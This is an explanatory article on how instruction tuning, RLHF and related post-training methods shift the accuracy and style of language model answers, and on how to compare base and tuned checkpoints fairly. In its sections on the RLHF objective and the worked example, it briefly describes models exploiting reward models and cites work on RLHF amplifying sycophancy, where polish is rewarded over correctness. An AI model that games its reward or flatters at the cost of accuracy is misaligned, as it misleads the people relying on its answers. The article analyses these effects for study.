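# How instruction tuning and RLHF change the correctness and style of language model outputs

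## What instruction tuning and RLHF do to a model's answers

A language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large body of it. Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then train the model further to answer questions as an assistant. Instruction tuning uses example answers, and RLHF uses human judgements about which of two answers is better. This further training changes what the model asserts, which may make it right more or less often, and it usually changes how the model sounds.

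### From continuing text to answering questions

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process to build up a passage. In pretraining, the first phase of training, developers adjust the model's weights (the numbers that govern its computations) to raise the probability of the tokens that actually come next in existing documents. Most of those documents come from the web, with code, books, academic papers and encyclopedias added, as Barolo (2026) explains in *From Tokens to Agents*, a guide for researchers. A base model is a language model that has had only this training.

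Pretraining does not favour replies that answer the question. On the web an answer often follows a question, but in a quiz or worksheet another question does. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2026), describes a base model that receives a question about the capital of France and goes on to ask about the capitals of Germany and Italy. The book also prints a real continuation from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. The prompt is the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order, a deadline in a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, completes the same prompt in two sentences that give the name and the dates of both terms. Both outputs contain the right name and differ mostly in the surrounding text.

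### The stages of training

Post-training is all the training that comes after the base model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the three steps of its standard early recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT.

Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), comes first. People, or now often other models, write answers to prompts, and developers train the base model on these pairs with the same next-token objective as in pretraining. They usually exclude the prompt's tokens from the loss, so the model learns to predict only the answers. Fixed markers separate the user's turn from the assistant's, and after enough examples the model learns to answer at the right marker and then stop. SFT trains the model to imitate the examples by raising the probability of whatever they contain, including their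 length, layout and mistakes. It has no way to mark one answer as worse than another.

To get information that example answers can't provide, developers pay raters to compare two or more answers to the same prompt and choose the best. They then train a reward model, typically a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, to score the chosen answer above the rejected one. Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two answers' scores equals the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first to the second. A difference of 1 corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1, so raters would prefer the higher-scoring answer in about 73% of comparisons. Because only differences matter, adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences.

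The reward model changes the assistant's answers only through the RLHF step. In this step, the SFT model generates answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the SFT model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Each answer gets a single score, so a wrong date, a friendly opening and a bulleted list all affect the same number, and the algorithm receives no other information about them.

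Direct preference optimization (DPO) also learns from preference pairs, but without a separate reward model. It adjusts the language model directly to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) still uses reinforcement learning but replaces the reward model with an automatic check. A typical check gives a reward of 1 if the final answer to a mathematics problem matches the known solution, or if a program passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Style then affects the reward only if it changes the chance of passing, though Lambert notes that many developers add small rewards for using a set format or keeping to one language, and penalties for length.

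Developers mix these steps freely. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, went through SFT on reasoning samples, a long run of RLVR, a second SFT on about 800,000 samples, and a final round of reinforcement learning that combined automatic checks with reward models. The developers of the most complex models do not publish full details. Readers can therefore infer little from the label "RLHF-trained" about which step gave a model a particular trait.

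### Correctness, style and tone

An answer is correct, as the word is used here, if what it asserts agrees with the facts or, for a task such as writing a program, if the output does what the prompt asked. Judging correctness requires no assumption about what the model "believes". Ouyang and colleagues likewise measure truthfulness, meaning whether the model's statements are true, and leave aside honesty, which would require comparing those statements with beliefs that nobody can observe.

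Style is how an answer is worded, laid out and pitched, as distinct from what it asserts. It includes length, headings, lists, emojis and tone. Tone conveys an attitude towards the reader or the subject, such as warmth, bluntness or confidence. Lambert illustrates tone with two replies that give much the same advice to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. The other first acknowledges that the situation is stressful, then suggests one practice run, a couple of main points and some rest.

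In practice, style and correctness overlap. Replacing "is" with "may be" softens the tone but also weakens the claim, and a longer answer has room for more claims, any of which can be false. In *Beyond “Just Style”*, an appendix to the book, Lambert argues that style is closely tied to the information itself, and shows answers to a question about RLHF from two training stages of one model family. The SFT model gives four paragraphs of prose. The version with DPO added gives similar information at greater length, with a numbered list and bold headings for applications and challenges. To judge which answer is more correct, a reader has to check the extra claims one at a time.

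### A model as a distribution over answers

A model usually gives different answers when asked the same question several times, because the software draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. A model therefore assigns a probability to every answer it could give to a prompt, and these probabilities form its output distribution. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) starts from this view, treating a language model as a probability distribution over texts.

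Many properties of a model can be calculated by adding up the probabilities of its possible answers. Its accuracy on a prompt is the total probability of the correct answers, and its tendency to use bullet points is the total probability of the answers that contain them. Because the probabilities of all answers always add up to 1, fine-tuning can only make some answers more likely by making others less likely.

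*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, gives a good example of why developers would want to change how a pretrained model answers. If half of all people hold a misconception, a model that predicts text well should reflect how common it is. Developers may want the model to recognize the misconception, but they do not want it to assert it in half of its replies.

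Researchers disagree about how much of post-training consists of moving probability among answers the base model could already give. The superficial alignment hypothesis, named in the paper *LIMA*, holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training mainly selects a format. Lambert rejects it, pointing out that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can lead a base model to write out long chains of reasoning and then score higher on many reasoning tests. Lambert's own view is similar to the hypothesis. It holds that post-training draws out potential already present in the base model, though Lambert expects this to be true mainly of lighter training recipes and less so of the compute-heavy training of frontier models. The two views are partly compatible, because making a chain of reasoning routine greatly changes what the model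 can do for a user, even if the base model would already have produced that chain once in ten thousand attempts.

### The RLHF objective and its solution

RLHF does not simply maximise the reward. The quantity it maximises, averaged over prompts, is

expected reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

The expected reward is the average score of the answers that the new model produces. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is normally the SFT model, not the base model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it is the average, over answers from the new model, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's new and old probabilities. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities, and large when the new model often produces answers that the old one almost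 never gave. Practitioners call it a distance, although swapping the two models generally gives a different number. The developer chooses the coefficient β (beta), which controls how strongly the penalty counts against the reward.

A reward model is reliable only on answers like those it learned from. Without the penalty, a model trained to maximize the reward would soon move far from its starting point and produce answers that the reward model misjudges. The penalty also preserves variety. Korbak and colleagues point out that without it, the optimal model would give the single top-scoring answer every time, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

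With the penalty, the problem has an exact solution:

new probability = starting probability × exp(reward / β) ÷ Z

Here exp is the exponential function, and Z is the number that makes the new probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by a weight that grows exponentially with its reward. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. When we compare two answers to the same prompt, Z cancels, and the odds between them are multiplied by exp(difference in reward / β). If the Bradley–Terry assumption holds, this factor equals the odds that raters prefer one answer to the other when β = 1, and the square of those odds when β = 0.5.

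DPO has the same objective as RLHF but uses a different training method, derived from the same equation. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the equation to express the reward in terms of the probabilities: reward = β × log(new probability / starting probability), plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. A preference depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the common term cancels. This leaves a formula for the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another, using only probabilities that the new and starting models can compute. Training then adjusts the new model until the formula fits the raters' recorded choices.

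Actual training only approaches this solution, because the algorithm works from a finite sample of answers and changes weights that all prompts share. An adjustment for one question can therefore alter the answers to another. The formula is still the best guide to which way a given reward will shift a model's answers.

### A worked example with four answers

In a hypothetical example, each possible answer to a factual question is either correct or wrong, and its style is either plain or polished. The starting model gives correct-plain answers 30% of the time, correct-polished 10%, wrong-plain 40% and wrong-polished 20%, so its answers are correct 40% of the time and polished 30% of the time. β is 0.5.

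Suppose first that raters can recognise a correct answer and also like polish, and that the reward model gives one point for each. Correct-polished answers score 2, wrong-plain answers score 0, and the other two kinds score 1. The weights exp(reward / 0.5) are then about 54.6 for a score of 2, 7.39 for a score of 1, and 1 for a score of 0. Multiplying each starting probability by its weight gives 2.22 for correct-plain, 5.46 for correct-polished, 0.40 for wrong-plain and 1.48 for wrong-polished. Dividing each by their total, 9.55, gives the new probabilities. The share of correct answers rises to about 80% and the share of polished answers to about 73%.

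| Kind of answer | Start | Reward for correctness and polish | Reward for polish only | Reward for correctness only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain | 30% | 23.2% | 10.3% | 62.3% |
| Correct, polished | 10% | 57.1% | 25.3% | 20.8% |
| Wrong, plain | 40% | 4.2% | 13.7% | 11.2% |
| Wrong, polished | 20% | 15.5% | 50.7% | 5.6% |
| **All correct** | 40% | 80.3% | 35.6% | 83.1% |
| **All polished** | 30% | 72.6% | 76.0% | 26.4% |

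The KL penalty keeps the model from giving only correct-polished answers. In the new distribution, the average reward is 1.53 and the KL divergence is 0.80, so the objective is 1.53 − 0.5 × 0.80 = 1.13. A model that gave only correct-polished answers would get the full reward of 2, but its divergence would be 2.30 and its objective only 0.85. Leaving the original distribution unchanged gives an objective of 0.70.

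Now suppose that the raters cannot tell whether an answer is correct, perhaps because the question is too specialised, and that they reward only polish. The share of polished answers rises to 76%, slightly higher than in the previous case, and accuracy falls from 40% to about 36%. The raters did not prefer wrong answers. Accuracy falls because training shifts probability towards polished answers, and in the starting distribution only a third of those were correct, compared with three-sevenths of the plain ones.

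The same reward would have raised accuracy in a model that started with 20% correct-plain, 20% correct-polished, 50% wrong-plain and 10% wrong-polished answers. This model is also right 40% of the time and polished 30% of the time, but two-thirds of its polished answers are correct. Rewarding polish alone now raises accuracy to about 58%, while polish reaches 76% as before. Predicting the outcome therefore requires knowing how often accuracy and polish occur together before training, as well as the overall rate of each.

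*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that this kind of training makes any trait of an answer more common if and only if the trait is positively correlated with the weight exp(reward / β) among the starting model's answers. For a yes-or-no trait, this means the average weight must be higher among answers that have the trait than among those that don't. With the original starting model and the polish-only reward, the average weight is 2.60 among correct answers and 3.13 among wrong ones, so correctness declines. The size of the shift also depends on how evenly the trait divides the starting answers, and a trait that nearly all or almost none of them have tends to become only slightly more or less common.

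The rule applies to style as well as correctness, so style can shift even when no one has expressed a preference about it. In the last column of the table, the reward is for correctness only, as in RLVR. Accuracy rises to 83%, but the share of polished answers falls from 30% to 26% because the starting model's correct answers were polished slightly less often than its wrong ones.

A single training signal therefore changes both correctness and style, and its effect on correctness depends heavily on what the raters or the automatic check can verify. Raters generally fall between the two cases above, catching some errors and missing others. Lowering β strengthens the reward's effect on the answers. With the polish-only reward and β at 0.25, polish reaches 96% and accuracy slips to 34%, close to the one-third of polished answers that were correct at the start. A large change in style can therefore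 come with a small change in accuracy, so how much the style changes is a poor guide to how much the accuracy does.

Lambert reports that developers of reasoning models often remove the KL penalty, partly because an automatic check is harder to exploit than a reward model. Without the penalty, the formula no longer has a single solution, and a model that always gives the same correct answer scores as well as one that varies its correct answers. With a very small penalty and a reward for correctness, the ideal result is the starting model with its wrong answers filtered out, which in this example leaves plain and polished answers in their original ratio of three to one. But a small penalty may not preserve this variety in practice. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses the case in which the network cannot represent the filtered distribution exactly. In that case, as β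 shrinks, any gain in the share of correct answers comes to outweigh closeness to the starting model, and training tends towards a narrow set of answers.

In the example, the starting probabilities and the reward are known, but someone studying a commercial assistant usually knows neither. Such a model is a black box, which means users can send it prompts and read its answers but cannot inspect its weights, training or internal probabilities. They must estimate its distribution by sampling many answers to the same prompt. Barolo distinguishes proprietary models, whose makers decide what to disclose, from open-weight models such as Llama 3, which anyone can download and run but whose training data may remain private. A few projects, including the OLMo 2 family from the research institute Ai2, also release the data, code, training logs and checkpoints (copies of the model saved at successive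 points in training).

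## Setting up a fair comparison between a base model and its fine-tuned versions

To measure how fine-tuning changes a model's answers, an experimenter asks the model the same questions before and after fine-tuning and compares the results. But the two versions usually need different prompts, their developers recommend different settings, and their answers come in different formats. Each of these differences can change a score as much as the fine-tuning did.

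### Choosing the checkpoints

The easiest comparison is between a base model and the "instruct" version that its developer released with it. The two differ by all the training the developer did in between: SFT, preference training, often reinforcement learning, training to refuse dangerous requests, and training in a chat format. If the instruct version writes longer answers and gets fewer trivia questions right, the comparison can't show which step was responsible.

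Some developers release a checkpoint after every training stage. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists several such families, including OLMo 2 at four sizes, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. Subtracting the base model's score from the SFT model's gives the effect of SFT, and subtracting the SFT model's score from the DPO model's gives the effect of preference training on top of that particular SFT. Olmo 3 also has "RL-Zero" versions, which Ai2 trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

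Subtracting one checkpoint's results from another's isolates the effect of a training stage only if the later checkpoint was trained directly from the earlier one. Olmo 3's Instruct SFT model starts from the SFT version of the reasoning model, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), so the difference between it and the base model reflects two rounds of SFT. The same label can also cover different training methods. *Coopshift* (2026) compares base, SFT and "aligned" checkpoints from seven model lines, but "aligned" means DPO for Olmo 3, RLHF for InternLM2 and another form of reinforcement learning for DeepSeekMath.

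The measured effect of post-training also depends on which base checkpoint is used for comparison. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a midtraining phase, late in the training of the base model, that deliberately includes instruction data and reasoning traces. In a test on an intermediate data mix, adding these raised the base model's average mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7. In *How2Everything* (2026), which tests models on how-to procedures, the smallest OLMo 2 model scored 1.6 after pretraining, 6.4 after midtraining and 6.0 after post-training. Post-training therefore slightly lowered the score of the released base model, which had already been through midtraining, but the final score was still nearly four times the score at the end of pretraining.

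Developers rarely release base checkpoints for frontier models. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) had none for the frontier models they studied, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The open-weight model Qwen 3 32B also has no public base version. Most direct evidence about fine-tuning therefore comes from smaller open models, and applying it to frontier assistants is an extrapolation.

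### Prompting a base model

A base model may continue a question with more questions, so experimenters use few-shot prompting. The prompt puts a few worked examples before the new question, which makes an answer in the same format the likely continuation. Fine-tuned models usually get the question alone. Ettinger and colleagues test base models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with eight worked examples before each problem. Their standard test for reasoning models, which *Ambient LLMs* (2026) reuses, has a chat format and no examples. The difference between the two published scores therefore reflects both the training and the prompt.

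The examples in a prompt can also influence the content of the answers. Chlapanis and colleagues asked models to list four properties or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns, sorted the responses into categories such as emotions and internal states, and measured how well each model's pattern correlated with people's. With their original one-example prompt, more than half of the base models' outputs did not parse as four properties. They then gave both base and tuned versions a prompt with three examples. The base versions of two larger Gemma models still failed to produce usable lists, which left two pairs of base and tuned models to compare.

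| Model | Prompt | Correlation with people | Share of internal-state answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, tuned | chat, 1 example | 0.270 | 22.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B, tuned | chat, 3 examples | 0.309 | 20.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B, tuned | plain text, 3 examples | 0.369 | 17.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | plain text, 3 examples | 0.411 | 23.9% |
| Qwen3 8B, tuned | chat, 1 example | 0.373 | 15.9% |
| Qwen3 8B, tuned | chat, 3 examples | 0.286 | 17.7% |
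| Qwen3 8B, tuned | plain text, 3 examples | 0.359 | 17.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, base | plain text, 3 examples | 0.453 | 22.5% |

Under the shared prompt, both base models resemble people more than their tuned versions do. But changing only the prompt shifts the tuned Gemma model's correlation by 0.10, more than twice the difference between the tuned and base models under the shared prompt. The gap between the two Gemma models' internal-state answers is 6.8 points under the shared prompt and 1.2 points when the tuned model gets the original chat prompt.

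The researchers also chose the two extra examples to emphasise a single category. The base models' answers shifted towards that category by about 6 to 8 percentage points, and the tuned models' by about 3 to 4. Such shifts are as large as the difference between base and tuned models that the experiment was meant to measure, and Chlapanis and colleagues accept that the comparison does not cleanly isolate the effect of tuning.

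Drawing the examples at random and repeating the test with several sets reduces the risk that one set skews the comparison. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) ran every condition under 24 randomly drawn prompt templates and averaged the results. Giving both versions identical prompts, as *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) does, removes one difference between the tests but may put the tuned model at a disadvantage. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models lose accuracy without their chat template, the fixed layout of markers around each turn of a conversation.

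No single prompt is fair to both versions, so it helps to run the tuned model twice, once with the base model's prompt and once in its own chat format. Both runs use the same weights, so the difference between them comes from the prompt. The later section on confidence describes a test that uses the chat format this way.

### Temperature, top-p and length limits

Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities from which the software draws each token. The software raises every probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, probabilities of 80% and 20% for two tokens become 94% and 6%, and at 0 the software always takes the most likely token. Top-p is a setting that keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities total at least p and discards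 the rest. If four tokens have probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, a top-p of 0.9 discards only the last.

Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine small reasoning models on three mathematics tests. Accuracy changed by up to 15 points when they varied the temperature between 0 and 1, and by up to 8 when they varied top-p. Other tasks are less sensitive. *GYROval* (2026) found no significant difference between temperature 0 and the vendors' recommended settings for eleven models choosing between cultural values. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports substantial effects only when models reason at length, perhaps because changing an early token can change everything after it.

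Published scores also often come from different sampling settings and token limits. Ettinger and colleagues test base models on GSM8K at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.6, with at most 512 tokens per answer. For post-trained models, they raise top-p to 0.95, and the reasoning versions can use tens of thousands of tokens. A tight limit cuts off long reasoning before it reaches an answer. Base models tend to keep generating text after they answer, so the experimenter also needs a rule for where the answer ends.

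Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend finding the best temperature and top-p for each model. This is suitable for comparing how well the models will perform in use. For measuring how training changed the output distribution, sampling both versions with a temperature and top-p of 1 is better, because any other setting alters the distribution being measured.

Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of the randomness from a model's answers, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature for that reason. In one of Miller's hypothetical cases, a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between one-third and 1 across questions. Its expected accuracy is 67% at temperature 1 and 75% at temperature 0. Fine-tuning that only raised the probability of the answers this model already favored could therefore raise its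 accuracy by up to 8 points at temperature 1 without changing it at temperature 0.

### Finding and checking the answer

Scoring software has to find an answer before it can check it. Ettinger and colleagues found that when midtraining data contained the special markers of a chat format, the base model printed those markers in its answers. Its GSM8K score fell from 49.43 to 0, mostly because the software could no longer extract the answers. With the same chat layout written in ordinary text instead of special markers, the score was 46.02.

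Parsing can also exaggerate the benefit of training. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) rewarded a model for any final answer the checker could parse, right or wrong. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, still improved by about 29%, so some of the gain after RLVR may be better formatting. Scoring every answer twice helps separate gains in formatting from gains in correctness. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* uses a strict score, which requires the right format, and a content score, which accepts a correct answer in any format. Human raters confirmed 98.1% of the answers that only the content score had credited.

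The answer format requested in a prompt can reverse the result of a comparison. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) initially found that fine-tuning lowered commonsense accuracy by 3.0 points, with a deficit in all 12 fine-tuned versions. When the researchers repeated the 300 questions and asked for only the letter of the answer, fine-tuning instead raised accuracy by 1.7 points, and they withdrew the claim. The letter-only format did not work for logic questions, where the base model's accuracy fell to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing.

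Test questions sometimes leak into training data. Ettinger and colleagues found complete validation or test sets in existing datasets they had considered for midtraining. Removing the leaked material lowered scores substantially on some tests, such as the reading test DROP, but on GSM8K the model trained on the cleaned data did better. A leak in the post-training data affects only the tuned model and looks like a benefit of tuning, while a leak before the base checkpoint affects both versions. Legitimate practice material can have a similar effect to a post-training leak. SmolTalk2, a post-training dataset described in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), includes synthetic questions based on GSM8K's training set. The best safeguard is to test with questions newer than all the training data.

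A benchmark's answer key may be wrong. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked samples from fifteen popular benchmarks by inspecting every question on which at least one leading model was marked wrong. Of 300 GSM8K questions, they removed 26 as contradictory, ambiguous or otherwise flawed, including one that mentions both ten and twenty cattle stalls, and corrected the answer to another. That is 9% of the sample, although they report an error rate of 5% in the text. For most of the benchmarks, bad questions or labels accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures. The true number of flaws may be higher, because they did not inspect questions where every model's answer matched a wrong key.

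If 9% of the questions are flawed and neither version can score on them, a 10-point gain on the sound questions raises the overall score by only 9.1 points. The distortion is worse near the top of the scale, where a model that answers every sound question correctly still scores only 91%.

### How many questions are enough

Suppose a base model and its tuned version answer the same 1,000 questions once each. The base model gets 700 right and the tuned model 730.

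| | Tuned right | Tuned wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Base right** | 640 | 60 |
| **Base wrong** | 90 | 210 |

The tuned model correctly answered 90 questions that the base model got wrong, but missed 60 that the base model got right, for a net gain of 30 questions, or 3 percentage points. A paired test uses only these 150 questions, where the two models' results differ. If tuning had no overall effect, each would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, and the net change would have a standard error (its typical size by chance) of √150, or about 12.25 questions. The observed gain is about 2.4 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a change at least that large, in either direction, about 1.4% of the time.

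Suppose only the two totals are available. The standard error of each score is √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / 1,000), or about 1.4 points. If the scores are treated as independent, the standard error of their difference is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors, about 2.0 points. The same gain is now about 1.5 standard errors, below the usual threshold of 1.96. The unpaired calculation allows for the possibility that one model got easier questions, which cannot happen when both answer the same ones.

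The number of changed answers matters as well as the net gain. If tuning had corrected 200 wrong answers and made 170 right answers wrong, the totals would be the same, but the paired result would fall to about 1.6 standard errors. Published averages do not include these counts, so checking a small gain requires the results for each question.

Some answers change only because of random sampling. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recommends a null test, which compares two runs of the same model to show how many. Averaging several answers to each question reduces this noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For models that solve about half of them, a difference has to reach about 11 points to be significant in an unpaired test, about 8 in a paired test, and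 only 2 to 4 in a paired test that averages repeated answers.

If a model answers the same question ten times, the experimenter should average the scores and treat them as one result before comparing the models question by question. Several questions about one passage also provide less information than the same number of unrelated questions. Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on DROP. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that handles both paired and grouped results.

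Miller calculates that a test needs about 970 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference, assuming no sampling noise and a moderate correlation between the models' scores. If as many answers change as in the example above, the same formula gives about 1,300 questions. Very small tests are much less reliable. The 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition often used to test reasoning models, has 30 questions, so one answer is worth 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues advise at least ten runs on tests of this size, but repeated runs can't show how the models would do on a different 30 questions.

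These calculations apply to two particular checkpoints, so they do not show that repeating the training would have the same effect. Ettinger and colleagues ran the midtraining of their 32-billion-parameter model twice with different random seeds, and the resulting models scored about 3 points apart on GSM Symbolic, a variant of GSM8K. A general claim about a training method needs evidence from several training runs or several model families.

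## Measuring accuracy before and after fine-tuning

Accuracy can rise after fine-tuning because the model has learned something new, or because it more often gives correct answers it could already produce. Accuracy can fall because training has erased knowledge or made the model less likely to use it. Most of the evidence suggests that training on human feedback adds little knowledge but makes models more reliable at using what they have, though it sometimes worsens performance on tasks the feedback does not cover. Researchers still dispute how far this also holds for reinforcement learning with automatic checks.

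### The alignment tax

An alignment tax is a loss of benchmark accuracy caused by training a model to follow human preferences. Ouyang and colleagues measured one in 2022 when they trained InstructGPT from OpenAI's base model, GPT-3. Raters preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters, to those from GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They even preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the full-sized GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made up information at a rate of 21%, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

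The benchmark results were mixed. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, all with worked examples in the prompt. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. RTE tests whether a model can tell if a passage supports a statement, and HellaSwag tests whether it can pick the most sensible continuation of a text. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension. The translation score measures overlap with a reference translation.

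| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (true and informative) | 25.1 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |
| RTE | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

RLHF tripled the TruthfulQA score but left the model almost 18 points below GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and 13 points below it on translation. Some of the lost accuracy came with SFT, which accounts for all of the loss on HellaSwag but none on DROP. This division of the losses between SFT and RLHF is approximate, because the RLHF runs started from separately trained SFT models whose training data included 10% pretraining text. RTE has only 277 questions, so the smaller differences on it could easily be due to chance.

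To counter these declines, Ouyang and colleagues alternated the RLHF updates with next-token training on pretraining text (last column). This returned the SQuADv2 score to GPT-3's level, raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, and recovered most of the losses on DROP and translation, without reducing the raters' preference for the model.

Strengthening the KL penalty did not work as well. On the smallest model, even a penalty 100 times the default failed to restore the reading scores, and it sharply reduced the reward. The scores probably did not recover because the penalty compares the new and old models only on answers to the training prompts, which are much less varied than pretraining text. Those prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and more than half asked for open-ended writing or ideas, so the penalty probably did little to limit changes on benchmark-style reading tasks.

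That mismatch also explains why raters were so pleased with a model that had lost accuracy. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public language tasks written as instructions, and raters clearly preferred InstructGPT to both resulting models. Question answering and classification made up less than a fifth of customers' requests.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) found that RLHF's effect on accuracy depends on model size. The paper reports average accuracy over seven benchmarks for a range of Anthropic models. Small models lost accuracy after RLHF. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters gained accuracy when the prompt contained only the question, and stayed level when it included worked examples. This pattern suggests that RLHF mainly helped the larger models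 work out what kind of answer was expected, which the examples would have shown them anyway. TriviaQA, the most direct test of factual recall in the set, was the only benchmark on which the larger models did not improve. Bai and colleagues warn that extrapolating from small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions.

Later measurements on large models also showed little or no loss of accuracy. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) compares DeepMind's dialogue model Sparrow with the base model Chinchilla, prompted to act as a dialogue assistant. Sparrow scored negligibly lower on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and no lower on TruthfulQA. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the base model averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams and the RLHF model averaged 74.0%, although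 RLHF made the model's confidence less well calibrated.

The GPT-4 exam prompts included worked questions with explanations, so the base model did not have to guess the format. The nearly equal average scores of the base and RLHF models are therefore good evidence that RLHF left the knowledge needed for these exams largely intact. But similar averages can hide gains on some exams and losses on others, and multiple-choice questions don't measure how well a model recalls answers without seeing the options.

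Small models still got worse at some tasks after RLHF. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) instruction-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B and then trained it to score well under a reward model. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension steadily worsened, while common-sense accuracy first rose and then fell. The researchers measured these changes against the instruction-tuned model, so the results exclude any losses from instruction tuning itself.

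Lin and colleagues then tried averaging the weights from before and after RLHF:

averaged weights = (1 − α) × old weights + α × new weights

Averaging the two models gives the old model at α = 0 and the new one at α = 1. Values in between recover some of the lost accuracy but give up some of the reward. Nearly every other method tested, including stopping early and penalising changes to the weights, lost more reward for the same recovery in accuracy. On two of three benchmarks, averaging also did better than mixing in pretraining data, even with four times as much pretraining data as RLHF data. That amount of pretraining data was still only about 0.01% of the original pretraining set. Choosing a different α for different parts of the network improved the results further.

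The alignment tax still appears in later work. *SPRI* (2025), which tests a way of writing synthetic training answers, reports that post-trained models scored lower than their base versions on HellaSwag and on MUSR, a test of multi-step reasoning about stories. HellaSwag is close to the base model's original task of predicting how a text continues, so a lower score on it doesn't necessarily mean that the model knows less about the world.

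### What each training stage does to accuracy

The InstructGPT results come from a single training recipe. *GPT-Fathom* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested a longer line of OpenAI models under one set of conditions. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine, the models had to answer from memory, with one worked example. The base model code-davinci-002 scored 29.2%, its instruction-tuned successor text-davinci-002 scored 28.2%, and text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with RLHF, scored 38.1%. In the preceding generation, GPT-3 scored 17.8% and an early instruction-tuned version scored 7.1%.

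Factual recall appears to improve with RLHF here, whereas Bai and colleagues saw no such gain on TriviaQA. Training on comparisons between answers is unlikely to have taught the model so many new facts. Instead, text-davinci-003 may have put facts learned in earlier training into the short form that the scoring requires, or it may have attempted more of the questions. OpenAI has not published everything that changed between these models, so the gain may not be due to RLHF alone.

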